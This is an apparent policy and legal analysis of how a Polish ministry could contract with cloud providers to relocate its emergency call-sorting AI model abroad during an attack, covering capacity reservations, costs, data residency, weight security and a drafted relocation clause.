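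A ministry can't run its model on whichever accelerators happen to be free. Engineers split a large model across several chips according to how much memory each has, and prepare its software for one family of chips. A model set up for Nvidia's GPUs will not run on Google's or AWS's own chips until engineers have converted and tested it, which can take weeks. If the contract promises only "equivalent" capacity, the provider might therefore supply machines that the ministry can't use during the crisis. The contract should list the machine types on which the ministry has already run its model.

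In a crisis, many customers leave at once and tend to head for the same places. *Conflict and the Cloud* (McCann, 2026) reports that AWS advised Gulf customers to move to the United States, Europe or Asia Pacific. Startmag's *The Emirates shift data traffic abroad after the attack on AWS facilities*, citing Reuters, reports that companies preferred India and Singapore. Neither article describes AWS turning a customer away in any of these places, but the affected services were mostly banking and business software, which can run on ordinary servers. The Gulf crisis therefore does not show whether a customer who needed AI accelerators would have found them. In a Polish crisis, many customers would probably try Frankfurt first because it is close. Madrid might be less crowded, but it could have fewer accelerators.

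The head of a software supplier told McCann that it restored secure conferencing for one Gulf customer in under six hours, using a self-hosted system the customer already had instead of cloud machines. A government could likewise keep a few AI servers of its own abroad, though it would have to maintain and replace them.

### Ways to secure machines

| Method | What the customer pays beforehand | Main weakness |
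|---|---|---|
| On-demand purchase | Nothing | The region may have no machines free |
| Standing reservation | Full price of the reserved machines | Expensive while idle |
| Running copy that can grow | Price of the small copy | Growth depends on free machines |
| Option to call up capacity | An annual fee | The provider may be unable to deliver |
| Shared reserve | Part of the cost | Several members may need it at once |
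| Displacement of less urgent work | Little beyond the cost of the machines | The other work stops |

Buying capacity on demand works when the region has spare machines. Microsoft offers a tool that tries several machine types and regions, but says "There's no magic when a datacenter is full." Making a reservation after the crisis has begun is no safer, because the provider still has to find free machines. If a request fails for lack of capacity, AWS suggests trying later, trying another zone or asking for less. Microsoft grants a request only if it can supply every machine, so a recovery script should request machines in smaller batches.

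With a standing reservation, the ministry holds the machines it needs before demand surges. Running a small copy of the workload and expanding it when needed costs less, because the ministry reserves only part of the capacity. Microsoft's *Overallocate capacity reservation* explains that customers can start more machines than they have reserved if Azure has room, but the availability commitment does not cover the extra machines.

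An option would let the ministry claim machines at a few hours' notice in return for an annual fee. The standard reservations of the three hyperscalers do not work this way. The closest equivalent is a reservation for a future date, which AWS allows up to 120 days ahead (*Amazon EC2 Future-dated Capacity Reservations Now Supports Cancellation*, 2026). But the customer has to name the date, and the ministry cannot know in advance when an attack will come. It would therefore have to negotiate an option and ask where the machines would come from, because a provider that sells the same spare accelerators to ten customers can supply only one of them if all ten claim them at once.

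Public bodies can also share the cost of one reserve. Under Microsoft's *Share a Capacity Reservation Group (Preview)*, up to 100 Azure subscriptions (separate customer accounts) can share a reservation. But the preview version does not support restarting machines in a scale set (a group that Azure manages together) from a shared reservation during a zone outage, which is one of the times when the ministry would most need them.

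AWS customers can share reservations with other accounts, but the service terms of July 2026 expressly prohibit reselling them. According to ConductAtlas (2026), AWS may cancel a reservation or shut down the machines running on it if it suspects resale. Two governments that plan to split the cost of a reservation should therefore get AWS's written agreement first. They should also be unlikely to need the capacity at the same time, as with Poland and Portugal. Four Polish ministries sharing a reservation would probably all need it at once.

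Displacement lets reserved machines do other work until they are needed. AWS's *On-Demand Capacity Reservations and Capacity Blocks for ML* describes interruptible reservations, which let a customer lend unused machines to other work in its account and take them back when needed. The ministry could use its reserve in Madrid to compile statistics or train models until the order to move arrives. AWS's *Capacity Reservation Resource Groups now support Amazon EC2 Capacity Blocks* (2026) reports that, since August 2026, customers have also been able to put every type of reservation into one group. This makes it easier for a recovery script to use whatever the ministry has reserved.

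A provider could do the same on a larger scale, because it sells some machines at a discount on condition that it can take them back. The ministry could ask it to agree to reclaim those machines for emergency services before it refuses a request for capacity. Without such a term, the provider decides who comes first. Morgan Lewis advises customers to check the provider's rights to reallocate resources and prioritise workloads during a shortage.

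### What AWS, Azure and Google reservations cover

| | AWS | Azure | Google Cloud |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location | One zone | One region, or one zone within it | One zone |
| Commitment for an immediate reservation | None, cancel at any time | None, cancel at any time | None, cancel at any time |
| Large AI machines | Immediate reservation if free, or Capacity Blocks of up to six months | ND series excluded | Newest types only by advance booking |
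| Sharing | With other AWS accounts, no resale | Up to 100 subscriptions, in preview | Up to 100 projects in one organisation |
| Use with rented dedicated servers | Excluded | Excluded | Excluded |

All three companies charge for reserved machines whether or not the customer uses them. AWS's *Reserve compute capacity with EC2 On-Demand Capacity Reservations* promises access for as long as the customer needs the machines. Reserved machines count towards the account's quota, which is another reason to raise the quota early. AWS does not promise that a hibernated machine, one that has saved its memory to disk and shut down, can resume inside a reservation, so a ministry that hibernates its standby machines to save money might be unable to resume them.

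AWS accepts future-dated reservations for only eight families of machine, which exclude P and Trn, the families with its most powerful accelerators. It sells Capacity Blocks for these instead, and in June it extended them to its regions for the US government (AWS, 2026). Customers can book one to 64 machines for up to six months, no more than eight weeks in advance. A year-round reserve would therefore need at least two bookings in a row, and the ministry could not be sure of getting the second. It also can't change or cancel a block (AWS, *Cancel a Capacity Reservation*, 2026). In a block's last 30 minutes, or 60 for the largest linked systems, AWS may shut the machines down without notice.

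Azure has a more serious gap. Microsoft's *On-demand capacity reservation* lists the ND series, which includes its machine with eight Nvidia H200 accelerators, as unsupported. Some smaller GPU machines qualify, but a customer with a large model would have to negotiate. Even for supported machines, the standard compensation is modest. In Microsoft's example, the customer gets a 10% credit when a reserved machine is unavailable for 55 minutes and nothing when it is unavailable for 15. Microsoft appears to stop counting downtime in the example 15 minutes after a failed attempt unless the customer tries again, so the recovery script should keep trying. The contract needs a stronger remedy for refused capacity, because a credit would not keep the call-sorting service running.

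According to Google Cloud's *Choose a reservation type*, customers cannot immediately create reservations for the newest accelerators. They can book many of these machines through a calendar for up to 90 days, or ask their account team for a longer contract. Google also offers ordinary future reservations for some older GPUs. It usually takes five days to review these requests, according to *About future reservation requests*. After approval, Google promises only "commercially reasonable efforts" to deliver on time, though it gives these customers priority over those without an approved reservation for the same machines. Google is likely to decline a GPU reservation request for less than a year unless the customer has discussed it with the sales team.

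An existing reservation secures capacity much more firmly than an approved request for one. According to Google Cloud's *About reservations*, Google checks that the machines are available before it creates a reservation, then keeps them for the customer until the reservation ends. The ministry should therefore reserve machines well before a crisis and start them in every drill.

### An example with 64 accelerators

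Suppose the ministry needs 64 accelerators to sort 2,400 calls in its busiest hour. The annual cost of a reserve is the number of accelerators × the hourly price of each × 8,760 hours. At an illustrative $3 an hour per accelerator, reserving all 64 costs $1,681,920 a year and reserving 16 costs $420,480.

The real price could be much higher. At AWS's January rate for Northern California, a machine with eight H200s works out at about $6.22 per accelerator. The table compares the two prices and assumes that each accelerator handles an equal share of the calls:

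| Accelerators reserved | Calls an hour | Annual cost at $3 | Annual cost at $6.22 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 600 | $420,000 | $870,000 |
| 32 | 1,200 | $840,000 | $1.74 million |
| 48 | 1,800 | $1.26 million | $2.61 million |
| 64 | 2,400 | $1.68 million | $3.49 million |

Sixteen accelerators are also about the fewest that can hold the ministry's model in its normal form. Each H200 has 141 GB of memory, according to Microsoft, so sixteen of them, split evenly between two machines, have 2,256 GB in total. The model's weights take up 2 TB, which leaves about 256 GB for the calls in progress. The model needs both machines, so the service stops if either one fails.

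Engineers can often store each weight in one byte instead of two with little loss of accuracy. That cuts the model to 1 TB, so each machine can hold a complete copy. The ministry could then reserve the two machines in different zones and keep half its capacity if one zone failed. The ministry would first have to test the compressed model on stored calls.

Two machines can handle a quiet night, but at the evening peak they would leave 1,800 of the 2,400 calls unprocessed. One solution is to run the compressed model on one machine and a much smaller model on the other. If the small model is ten times as fast, it can give all 2,400 calls a first priority score and pass the 300 with the least certain scores to the compressed model. Dispatchers would check the scores more closely than usual, and the ministry could switch off extras such as written summaries.

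The other 48 accelerators come in six machines. Each machine adds capacity for 300 calls an hour, so the ministry should start using each one as soon as it gets it instead of waiting for all six. Renting the six on demand for 30 days would cost $103,680 at $3 an hour per accelerator. If the machines are available to rent when needed, the ministry would pay about $524,000 that year, including the quarter reserve, which is less than a third of the cost of a full reserve.

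An option to call up the 48 accelerators when needed could reduce that risk. If a provider charged 20% of the normal price to keep them on call, the fee would be about $252,000 a year. The quarter reserve and the option together would cost about $673,000 a year, or 40% of the cost of a full reserve, plus the price of any machines the ministry called up.

The ministry could also use the reserve every day. With 48 accelerators in Warsaw and 16 in Madrid, it would pay for only the 64 it already needs, and staff would know that the foreign site works. But it would need permission to process calls in Spain in peacetime, and if Madrid failed on a busy evening, the machines in Warsaw could handle only 1,800 calls an hour. This is probably the best value for a service that can fall back on dispatchers, but a service that can't run at reduced capacity needs the full reserve.

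### Hosted models and where requests go

A customer that uses a hosted model needs enough capacity on the provider's shared machines rather than reserved machines of its own. All three hyperscalers can spread requests over several regions, which helps when one region is busy but weakens the provider's promise about where they are processed.

On Amazon Bedrock, AWS's service for hosted models, this feature is called cross-region inference. The customer sends a request to a source region, and Bedrock forwards it to one of the destination regions in a list called an inference profile. A geographic profile keeps requests within an area such as the EU. A global profile can use any commercial AWS region and costs about 10% less, according to AWS. Prompts and answers travel between regions, while the customer's databases stay where they are.

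Some prompts may also be stored abroad. The main edition of AWS's *Geographic cross-Region inference* states that data is stored only in the source region, but AWS's documentation for the European Sovereign Cloud makes an exception for data kept to detect abuse, which AWS stores in the destination region. AWS's *Supported Regions and models for inference profiles* also warns that requests may go to regions the customer has never enabled, and that prompts and answers may be stored there. The ministry should ask AWS which models require such storage before sending them callers' medical details.

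Azure offers similar choices under different names. A regional deployment handles requests in the chosen region, a data-zone deployment handles them anywhere within an area such as the EU, and a global deployment handles them anywhere Azure runs the model. With Google's global endpoint, Google selects the region for each request and the customer cannot control the choice.

Google Cloud's general location promise covers only stored data, and allows copies in other regions of the same country. It does not by itself limit where a model processes a request. The ministry would also need to check Google's separate location term for AI services.

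| Deployment | Where requests may go | Where stored data stays | Promise the customer gives up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bedrock, geographic | Listed regions in one area | Source region, apart from possible abuse-detection copies | Processing in one country |
| Bedrock, global | Any commercial AWS region | Source region, apart from possible abuse-detection copies | Processing in one area |
| Azure, regional | Chosen region | Chosen geography | None |
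| Azure, data zone | Anywhere in the zone | Chosen geography | Processing in one country |
| Azure, global | Any region where Azure runs the model | Chosen geography | Any limit on the place of processing |
| Google, global endpoint | Any region Google selects for the model | Depends on the service and its AI terms | Control over the place of processing |

For a Polish ministry, an EU profile or data zone is a reasonable compromise. Callers' data is processed only where the GDPR applies, and the provider can look for capacity in several regions. With Bedrock, the ministry can also get all the regions approved once, because AWS says the list in a geographic profile never changes. AWS adds each new commercial region to the global profile, so medical data could go to a country the ministry has never assessed.

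Even with cross-region inference, the ministry's software needs a second source region to fail over to if the first is destroyed, because each request still enters through a source region. Each source region needs a sufficient quota. To guarantee a rate of requests, the ministry can buy provisioned throughput (the hosted equivalent of a capacity reservation) if the provider offers it for that model.

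### Checking that the model is available

The ministry's inventory should already show whether Madrid has the same model version as Warsaw, but the provider may offer that version there only through global routing. The ministry would then have to give up the location promise to use it. The ministry should therefore add the deployment type to the inventory, and the date the provider plans to retire the version. If the ministry has trained a hosted model further on its own calls, it must also confirm that it can deploy the customised version in Madrid.

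Model developers can set their own limits on where their models are used. OpenAI and Anthropic publish lists of countries where customers may use their services, and those lists apply even where a cloud region is available. A move from Poland to Spain is unlikely to cause trouble, but a company that moves to an unlisted country could lose access to its model.

Some licence restrictions depend on where the customer is based. Meta's licence for its Llama 4 models, for example, withholds rights from companies whose main place of business is in the EU, so the restriction would still apply to a Polish company running the model in Singapore. The ministry should have the provider confirm in writing that the ministry's intended use is allowed in the receiving country, and should keep its substitute model ready on the reserved machines.

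### Protecting the weights at the receiving site

Model weights can take months and millions of dollars to produce, but they fit on a few disks. A thief who copies them can run the model without the owner knowing and may also recover any calls it has memorised. The standby copy is in Madrid long before any crisis, so the site needs full protection from the first day.

The data centre needs guards, cameras, locked racks and a record of everyone who enters. Two people should be present whenever someone opens a server that holds the model weights, and technicians should destroy failed disks on site. If the ministry has no right to inspect the data centre, it should ask for an audit report that covers that site. If the provider offers space in another company's data centre during a rush, the ministry should not move its weights there until it has seen an equivalent report.

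Some customers rent a dedicated server so that no one else's software runs on it, but none of the three companies' ordinary capacity reservations can be used with that service. This restriction matters less for large AI machines, because a virtual machine with eight accelerators usually takes up the whole server. The ministry should ask the provider to confirm that its virtual machines do.

Access to the weights should be more restricted than access to the service. The duty officer may need to start the model but has no reason to download it, and exporting the weight files should require approval from two people. The key service should release the decryption key only after verifying that the machine is running approved software. The machine should also check the weights' digital signature before loading them, since an attacker who altered them could make the model give urgent calls a low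 priority.

Limiting outgoing bandwidth can make theft much slower. The inference machines need very little, because each answer is only a few kilobytes. If a firewall limits them to 10 Mbit/s, sending out 2 TB takes about 18 days, which gives staff time to notice. The machines should not be able to control the firewall, and its alarms should also reach people in a second country in case nobody in Warsaw can respond.

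After the ministry moves its workloads back home, it may want to keep the standby site in Madrid. If it gives up the site, it should delete the model weights and destroy their encryption key so that any forgotten backup is unreadable.

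## Drafting the clause

The clause in this section is an original example for the ministry in Warsaw, not a published standard. A lawyer would have to adapt it to the ministry's contract and to Polish law.

Drafters have few existing clauses to copy. The standard cloud clauses in the European Commission's *Draft Commission Recommendation on non-binding model contractual terms on data access* (2025) follow the Data Act's slow timetable, and *Standard contractual clauses (SCCs)*, a web page from the German regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, describes them as a supplement to a contract. Two older kinds of contract are more useful. Under disaster recovery contracts, companies rent standby computers to customers whose own site has failed, and shipping contracts have war clauses that set out when a ship may leave a dangerous port.

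### Three designs

The simplest design gives the customer a right to move its workloads. It lifts the limit on where they can run but leaves all the work to the customer, whose staff must be able to log in and find available machines.

A clause that requires the provider to move workloads on request commits it to supplying engineers and machines and to meeting deadlines. Someone at the customer must still give the order, and the provider will want to limit what it may have to supply.

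Automatic failover is the fastest option because software moves the service as soon as it detects a failure. But it cannot move the service in response to a warning, and it can mistake a cut cable for a destroyed site. The backup site may then take over while the original is still running, and the two may send the same ambulance to different calls. Hadef & Partners also warns that automatic routing to a data centre abroad can break data localisation law.

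Some contracts combine designs. SAP's *Disaster Recovery Services and Customer Invoked Failover Services Service Description Documentation* (2022), from the German business software company, describes a recovery service that SAP itself starts after a disaster. Customers of some products can also buy the power to switch data centres themselves when there has been no disaster. The ministry needs all three designs, for different purposes:

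> 1.1 The Customer may copy, run and move the Listed Workloads in any Listed Region at any time.
>
> 1.2 When the Customer gives a Relocation Order, the Provider shall move the Listed Workloads and meet the deadlines in part 5.
>
> 1.3 Call sorting switches automatically from Warsaw to Madrid if the Warsaw service stops answering for 60 seconds and a monitor in a third country confirms the failure. Nothing else moves automatically.
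>
> 1.4 A move under this schedule does not breach any promise about where the Provider keeps data.

The monitor in paragraph 1.3 prevents a cut cable between the two cities from triggering a second live service. Paragraph 1.4 removes the conflict with the provider's standard data residency promise.

### The trigger

The trigger determines how much damage has to happen before the ministry can demand help. The table applies five possible triggers to the Gulf crisis. The times are in UTC, and those for the UAE come from IsDown's *Increased Error Rates* (2026), a copy of AWS's status posts.

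| Trigger | UAE | Bahrain |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of two zones | 2 March, 06:46 | April, by AWS's account |
| Provider mentions another region as an option | 1 March, 15:09 | 2 March, 22:29, for backups |
| Provider strongly recommends moving now | 3 March, 09:04 | 3 March, 09:04 or 16:40 |
| Official declaration that data centres should evacuate | None known | None known |
| Customer's own judgement | From 28 February | From 28 February |

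A clause triggered by the loss of two zones would have made a UAE customer wait more than 18 hours after the first impact. By then nobody could start a new machine in the region, and about four hours later AWS confirmed that its console and command-line tools were disrupted too. The loss of two zones would therefore have given the customer the right to move while removing most of its means of doing so. In Bahrain, MongoDB's customers had lost control of their databases before this trigger would have taken effect.

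The provider's advice comes earlier, but the exact wording of the trigger matters. At 15:09 on 1 March, AWS mentioned another region as one place where customers could restore their machines. It did not strongly recommend leaving until almost 42 hours later, at 09:04 on 3 March. That recommendation, posted in the UAE log, covered the whole Middle East, but it did not appear in the Bahraini log until 16:40. A suggestion should therefore be enough to trigger the clause, in any notice that covers the customer's region, even if it is posted in another region's log. The clause also needs another trigger, because a provider has a reason to delay advice that would give it new duties.

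Official declarations are even less dependable. The closest thing to one in the Gulf was the UAE central bank's waivers, which the press reported nine days after the first strike. A government ministry is better placed than a bank because it can arrange for its country's armed forces to warn it.

Some providers define a disaster in a way that excludes warnings. For its personnel software, SAP (2026) does not recognise a disaster while the main site has power and an internet connection. Under that rule, the ministry could not demand a move on the evening before an expected attack.

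Only the customer's own judgement could have triggered the clause before the first drone arrived. Abuwasel (2026), in *The Legal and Policy Fallout from Data Center Strikes*, points out that moving workloads out of a building with wrecked servers and no power is practically impossible.

Shipping lawyers have spent years working out how to word such a judgement. BIMCO's *War Risks Clause for Time Chartering 2025 (CONWARTIME 2025)* (2025), a standard clause from the shipping association, lets a ship leave an area if the master or owners reasonably judge that the ship may be exposed to war risks. The Swedish Club's *War Risks Clauses in Charter Parties* (2025), a guide from a marine insurer, explains that older versions required a "real likelihood" of danger, while newer ones require only that the area may be or become dangerous. BIMCO lowered the threshold after the *Triton Lark*, a 2012 English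 case in which the court had to weigh how likely a pirate attack was. A duty officer in Warsaw who had to decide at night whether to move cloud workloads could not make that kind of calculation either.

BIMCO's clause also applies if the danger already existed when the parties signed. The ministry needs the same wording, because Russia already has missiles in Kaliningrad and the provider could otherwise argue that nothing had changed.

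> 2.1 An Authorised Person may give a Relocation Order when:
>
> (a) two zones of the region in use have failed;
>
> (b) the Provider, in any notice that covers that region, mentions another region as an option;
>
> (c) the government or armed forces warn of an attack on the area; or
>
> (d) in the Authorised Person's reasonable judgement, the region is unsafe or may become so, even if the danger existed at signing.
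>
> 2.2 For an order under (d), the Customer shall send the Provider its reasons within 24 hours.

The other three conditions are useful even with (d) in place because they spare the ministry any argument about whether it acted reasonably and give the provider facts it can check if it cannot reach the ministry. Written reasons under (d) discourage careless orders. In guidance on the Gulf conflict, BIMCO (2026) likewise reminded shipowners to exercise their rights reasonably and on an objective basis.

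### Who gives the order

IDC's *Digital Fortresses in the Desert* (2026), an article by a market research company, describes Gulf teams working around the clock and making high-stakes decisions with incomplete information. A clause that required a committee to meet would make this worse. In 11:11 Systems' *Infrastructure Recovery Service Terms* (2023), a disaster recovery contract, one of the customer's designated representatives declares the disaster. The ministry can do the same:

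> 3.1 The Customer names five Authorised Persons, at least two of whom work outside Warsaw. Any one of them may give a Relocation Order by telephone. The Provider calls back on a registered number and asks for a code.
>
> 3.2 If a condition in 2.1(a) to (c) holds and no Authorised Person answers for ten minutes, the Provider shall start the Listed Workloads in the first available Listed Region.
>
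> 3.3 Shutting down the home service, exporting model weights or deleting data requires two Authorised Persons.

One person may order the start of a second copy because this is easy to reverse. An impostor who got past the code would only have started the ministry's own service in a country the ministry had approved. Deletion requires a second person because it cannot be undone.

The ten-minute period in 3.2 matches the ministry's own time for a decision. The provider is not allowed to act alone under (d), because doing so would require it to judge the military situation for its customer.

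### The list of destinations

Under BIMCO's clause, if the ship cannot safely unload at the agreed port and the customer does not name another within 72 hours, the owners may choose a safe port. An emergency service can't wait that long, so its contract should list alternative locations in advance.

> 4.1 The Listed Regions are Madrid, Frankfurt and Dublin, in that order. The Provider shall use the first one available unless the Relocation Order names another.
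>
> 4.2 The Customer may suspend or remove a region at any time by written message, with immediate effect.
>
> 4.3 A region leaves the list if sending the data there becomes unlawful, or if a company that the Customer has not approved takes over the site.
>
> 4.4 The Provider may remove a region only with 12 months' notice and after the Customer has accepted a replacement.
>
> 4.5 If a workload is already running in a region that leaves the list, the Provider shall keep it running until another region has taken over, unless the law forbids this.
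>
> 4.6 Within four hours of a move, the Provider shall start preparing the next region on the list.

Under paragraph 4.2, the ministry decides whether to remove a dangerous country from the list. Automatic removal could empty the list in a wide war after one drone had landed in each country. Paragraph 4.6 is there because of Kong's short stay in Bahrain.

The provider will probably resist 4.4. SAP keeps the right to change the location of its data centres at its sole discretion, subject to its contract with the customer. 11:11 Systems gives 60 days' notice of harmful changes to its recovery equipment, offers free tests and lets the customer terminate. Sixty days could be enough to test new equipment in the same country, but the ministry would also need its regulators to approve a move to a new country.

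### Deadlines

Each deadline comes from an RTO or RPO in the ministry's inventory. For call sorting, the provider gets the ten minutes that remain after the ministry has made its decision and done its checks.

| Provider's duty | Deadline after the order | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Confirm the order by telephone | 5 minutes | Work begins at once, so this causes no delay |
| Switch the database and redirect calls | 10 minutes | 30-minute RTO |
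| Make the retrieval database available | 50 minutes | 1-hour RTO, less 10 minutes to decide |
| Supply the first extra AI machine | 4 hours | A smaller model can cover the gap |
| Supply all six extra AI machines | 24 hours | Full capacity by the next evening's peak |
| Make old recordings readable | 1 week | 1-week RTO |

> 5.1 The Provider shall meet the deadlines in the table. They run from the end of the Authorised Person's call or, under 3.2, from the end of the ten minutes.
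>
> 5.2 The copy of live records abroad shall never be more than 30 seconds old.
>
> 5.3 In a region where the Customer has no running copy, the Provider shall restore call sorting within four hours.
>
> 5.4 The Customer's failure to do something on which a duty depends excuses the Provider only from work that the failure prevents, and only if the Provider had warned the Customer of the failure.

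These are demanding terms. SAP's standard recovery time is 12 hours, or 4 hours in some cases, and its usual limit on data loss over long distances is 30 minutes. It offers zero data loss only between certain data centres that are typically less than 50 to 80 km apart. The ministry can ask for ten minutes because its service in Madrid is already running. A customer that keeps only backups abroad should expect deadlines closer to SAP's.

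Paragraph 5.4 deals with a common exception. SAP may be excused if it cannot perform because the customer has modified the software in certain ways or let its systems outgrow the agreed size. That is reasonable, but a customer may not know that it has done either until an attack happens. The ministry should also set an availability level for the time after the move. SAP promises at least 95% while a system runs at the second site, which allows up to 36 hours of downtime in a 30-day month.

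### Personal data, sub-processors and security

A new server location typically changes the sub-processing too, as Hadef & Partners note, so the clause completes the notice and consent steps in advance:

> 6.1 This schedule is the Customer's documented instruction to process personal data in the Listed Regions for standby copies, drills and relocation.
>
> 6.2 The Customer approves the sub-processors in Annex B, which lists their sites and tasks for each region. The Provider may use another company in those regions only with the Customer's agreement.
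>
> 6.3 Each site shall meet the security standards that apply in Warsaw. Every year, the Provider shall supply an independent audit report that names the site and, on request, shall admit the Customer's inspectors once.
>
> 6.4 During a stay, the Provider shall record everyone who accesses the Customer's machines or data, and give the Customer that record every week.

Annex B should be as specific as possible. If it lists only "data centre contractors in Spain" as approved, the ministry has not really assessed anyone, and a data protection authority could object. The parties should review the annex once a year. If a hyperscaler refuses the inspection in 6.3, an auditor whom both sides trust could inspect the site for several customers at once.

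### Price and rehearsals

The provider needs some protection against false alarms. Law Insider's *Multiple Disaster Protection Sample Clauses* includes wording from SunGard, a disaster recovery company, that uses a declaration fee to discourage unnecessary orders. Another sample in the collection credits up to a quarter of the fee against each of the first four days' usage charges. A customer with a real emergency therefore recovers most or all of the fee, while one that cancels early pays for the disruption.

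> 7.1 The Customer shall pay an annual standby fee. It shall pay for extra machines at the list price that applied 30 days before the order.
>
> 7.2 An order under 2.1(d) costs $10,000. The Provider shall credit $2,500 of this against the charges for each of the first four days.
>
> 7.3 Charges for the home region stop while the Customer cannot use it.
>
> 7.4 The Provider may recover other costs that it paid and can prove, up to $50,000. It needs the Customer's approval for anything above that.

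At the illustrative price of $3 an hour each, the ministry's 48 extra accelerators cost $3,456 a day. If it cancels after one full day, it pays $10,956, including the unrefunded part of the fee. After four days it has paid $13,824, the price of the accelerators alone. The fee should stay this low, because a duty officer who fears a large bill may wait for more evidence.

Paragraph 7.3 entitles the ministry to a billing suspension like the one Amazon granted in the Gulf. The proof of costs in 7.4 follows BIMCO's clause, under which the customer repays shipowners only the extra insurance costs they have incurred, after discounts.

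> 8.1 Once a year, the Provider shall support a full drill of at least eight hours, with all connections to the home region cut.
>
> 8.2 The Provider may postpone a drill only because of a real emergency, and shall offer a new date within 30 days.
>
> 8.3 If the Provider causes a drill to fail, it shall repeat the drill within 30 days at its own cost.

Terms like these are fairly common. 11:11 Systems sells tests in eight-hour shifts, which it may cancel if another customer declares a disaster. The *Statement of Work* from the NRC, the American nuclear regulator, requires its contractor to provide test time every year and technical help before, during and after each test. But not every recovery service includes an annual drill; SAP does not run one for the standard version of its personnel software.

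### The stay, the return and deletion

Disaster recovery contracts tend to be written for short stays. 11:11 Systems lets customers use some of its recovery centre equipment for six weeks. After that, they can stay only until another customer declares a disaster and needs the same equipment. A Gulf customer with that contract that moved on 3 March 2026 would have lost its guaranteed use of the equipment on 14 April, more than two weeks before AWS announced that repairs would take months.

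> 9.1 The Customer may stay for 12 months and may extend the stay by six months at a time, with 60 days' notice.
>
> 9.2 The Customer decides when to return. The Provider shall keep the foreign service running until the Customer confirms in writing that the home service works and has all its records.
>
> 9.3 Within 30 days of that confirmation, the Provider shall delete all copies made for the stay, destroy their keys and certify that it has done so. It shall keep the permanent standby copy and anything that a legal order requires it to preserve.

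The written confirmation in 9.2 is meant to prevent anyone from deleting the only complete copy. The sequence in 11:11 Systems' contract is riskier because customers must remove or erase their data before the disaster or test ends. UNCITRAL treats retrieval and deletion as two steps of the same process, with an agreed period between them.

A contractual right to stay for 12 months does not extend a legal permission that expires after six.

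### Limits against misuse

A customer could use the clause to escape its own authorities. Suppose that after a serious accident, a regulator orders an AI developer to stop running a model. The developer announces that its home region may, in its reasonable judgement, become unsafe, and has the provider start the model in another country the next morning. An investigator who arrives with a warrant may find that the stored data is gone.

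Moving a server abroad does not usually end existing legal duties. The EU's AI Act, for example, can apply to a provider outside the Union that places a system on the EU market. But enforcement gets harder, because an inspector may need a foreign authority's help to see the server.

Shipping contracts offer only a partial model. BIMCO's clause lets a crew obey the ship's own government and any other government or group, recognised or not, that can enforce its orders. That protects a crew at gunpoint, but in a cloud contract the same wording would let a provider hand the ministry's data to an occupying army. The cloud clause therefore has to identify the authorities whose orders the provider may obey.

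> 10.1 A move does not end or suspend any lawful order, investigation, licence condition or safety duty that applied before it.
>
> 10.2 If an authority in Annex C has ordered a model or system stopped, the Provider may store an encrypted copy abroad but shall not start it without that authority's written consent.
>
> 10.3 Neither party may delete data or logs because of a move while they are needed for an investigation. The Customer shall keep the logs of every move for two years.
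>
> 10.4 Within 24 hours of a move, the Customer shall tell the authorities in Annex C what has moved, where it is and who holds the keys. Those authorities keep all the rights of access and inspection they had at home.
>
> 10.5 A model's safety monitoring and access controls shall be working before the model starts. While the model is abroad, the Customer shall get any approval that would have been needed at home before training it further or giving it a new use.
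>
> 10.6 If it is unclear whether an authority in Annex C can still act freely, the Provider shall follow the written view of the Customer's ambassador in the receiving country.

Allowing records under investigation to be copied abroad, while forbidding the use or deletion of the copy, protects both the bank and the investigation. A complete ban on moving such records would be simpler, but a large bank is almost always under some inquiry, so the ban would leave its records exposed to an attack that could also destroy the investigators' evidence.

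The provider may not know about every order against its customers, so the authorities should send stop orders to its legal contact as well as to the customer. A customer that hides a stop order is in breach. Regulators will also need a login and a contact person at the foreign site, and the annual drill should test both.

Paragraph 10.6 only partly solves the problem of rival governments, because an ambassador may be under pressure too. It also works only for a state customer, though a private company could appoint a law firm in the receiving country instead.

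These limits do not help a company that fears unlawful seizure by its own government, because the provider cannot reliably distinguish a persecuted company from one avoiding a product recall. The company should take its case to court, and the evacuation clause should cover danger to the service. Such seizures do happen, so some would consider this exclusion a serious gap.

### The provider's objections

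A provider will first object that its costs have no limit. It cannot know how large the ministry's systems will be in five years or how many engineers a move would take. SAP deals with this by tying its recovery duty to an agreed size. The ministry can accept a similar limit and update the figures every year:

> 11.1 The Provider's duties cover the Listed Workloads up to 110% of the size in Annex A. For anything larger, the Provider shall use reasonable efforts.

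The second objection is that other customers may claim the same spare machines at the same time. 11:11 Systems handles this by dividing its equipment into two classes. The first customer to declare a disaster gets exclusive use of "priority" equipment, while all affected customers have equal access to "shared" equipment.

The first rule encourages early declarations, because customers who expect a shortage have a reason to give their orders at the first rumour, before others do. Equal sharing removes that incentive, but each customer may then get too little to run its service, and emergency calls get no priority.

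> 11.2 Machines that the Customer has reserved remain the Customer's to use, regardless of other customers' needs. Before rationing other machines, the Provider shall reduce its own non-essential use of them. It shall then supply emergency services first and share the rest equally.
>
> 11.3 Every year, an independent auditor shall compare the number of machines the Provider has promised in each Listed Region with the number it has there, and report the ratio to the Customer.

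The provider may be unable to agree to 11.2 if it has given other customers a conflicting promise. For example, 11:11 Systems promises each customer that it will not grant anyone else greater rights to its recovery equipment. The ministry should ask about such promises before it negotiates a priority.

AWS has shown that a provider can cut its own use of capacity. Republic World's *Amazon Confirms Damage to AWS Centres in Dubai, Bahrain in 'Internal Memo'* (2026) quotes Amazon telling its teams to scale services down to the minimum needed for customers to migrate. The article says Amazon was trying to free capacity in unaffected regions, while Kantrowitz's account said it was in the damaged ones. The quoted sentences are ambiguous, though their subject fits Kantrowitz's account better.

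Staff safety is the hardest objection to dispute. Amazon put the safety of its personnel first in its statement on Bahrain, and IDC reports that closed airspace kept specialists and replacement hardware from reaching the region. The ministry should not ask anyone to carry disks out of a building under attack:

> 11.4 Nothing in this schedule requires anyone to enter or stay in a dangerous place. The Provider shall arrange its staff so that people outside the home country can perform every duty in parts 3 to 5.

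In return, the ministry accepts that it may lose anything that exists only in Warsaw. The provider cannot blame an unreachable Warsaw data centre for a failure to redirect calls to Madrid, because engineers in Dublin can redirect them without access to it.

### An invented 72-hour crisis

At 21:00 on a Thursday, the Polish government warns that missiles may hit Warsaw overnight, which satisfies 2.1(c). The duty officer gives the order at 21:08. The provider calls back, checks the code and confirms at 21:12. By 21:18 the database in Madrid has taken over and calls are going there. The ministry's staff finish their checks at 21:28. Callers notice nothing because the Warsaw site was still working when the calls moved.

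The ministry's two reserved machines in Madrid run the compressed model and the much smaller one. The first extra machine arrives at 00:30, within the four-hour deadline. Meanwhile, the provider prepares Frankfurt as the next fallback site.

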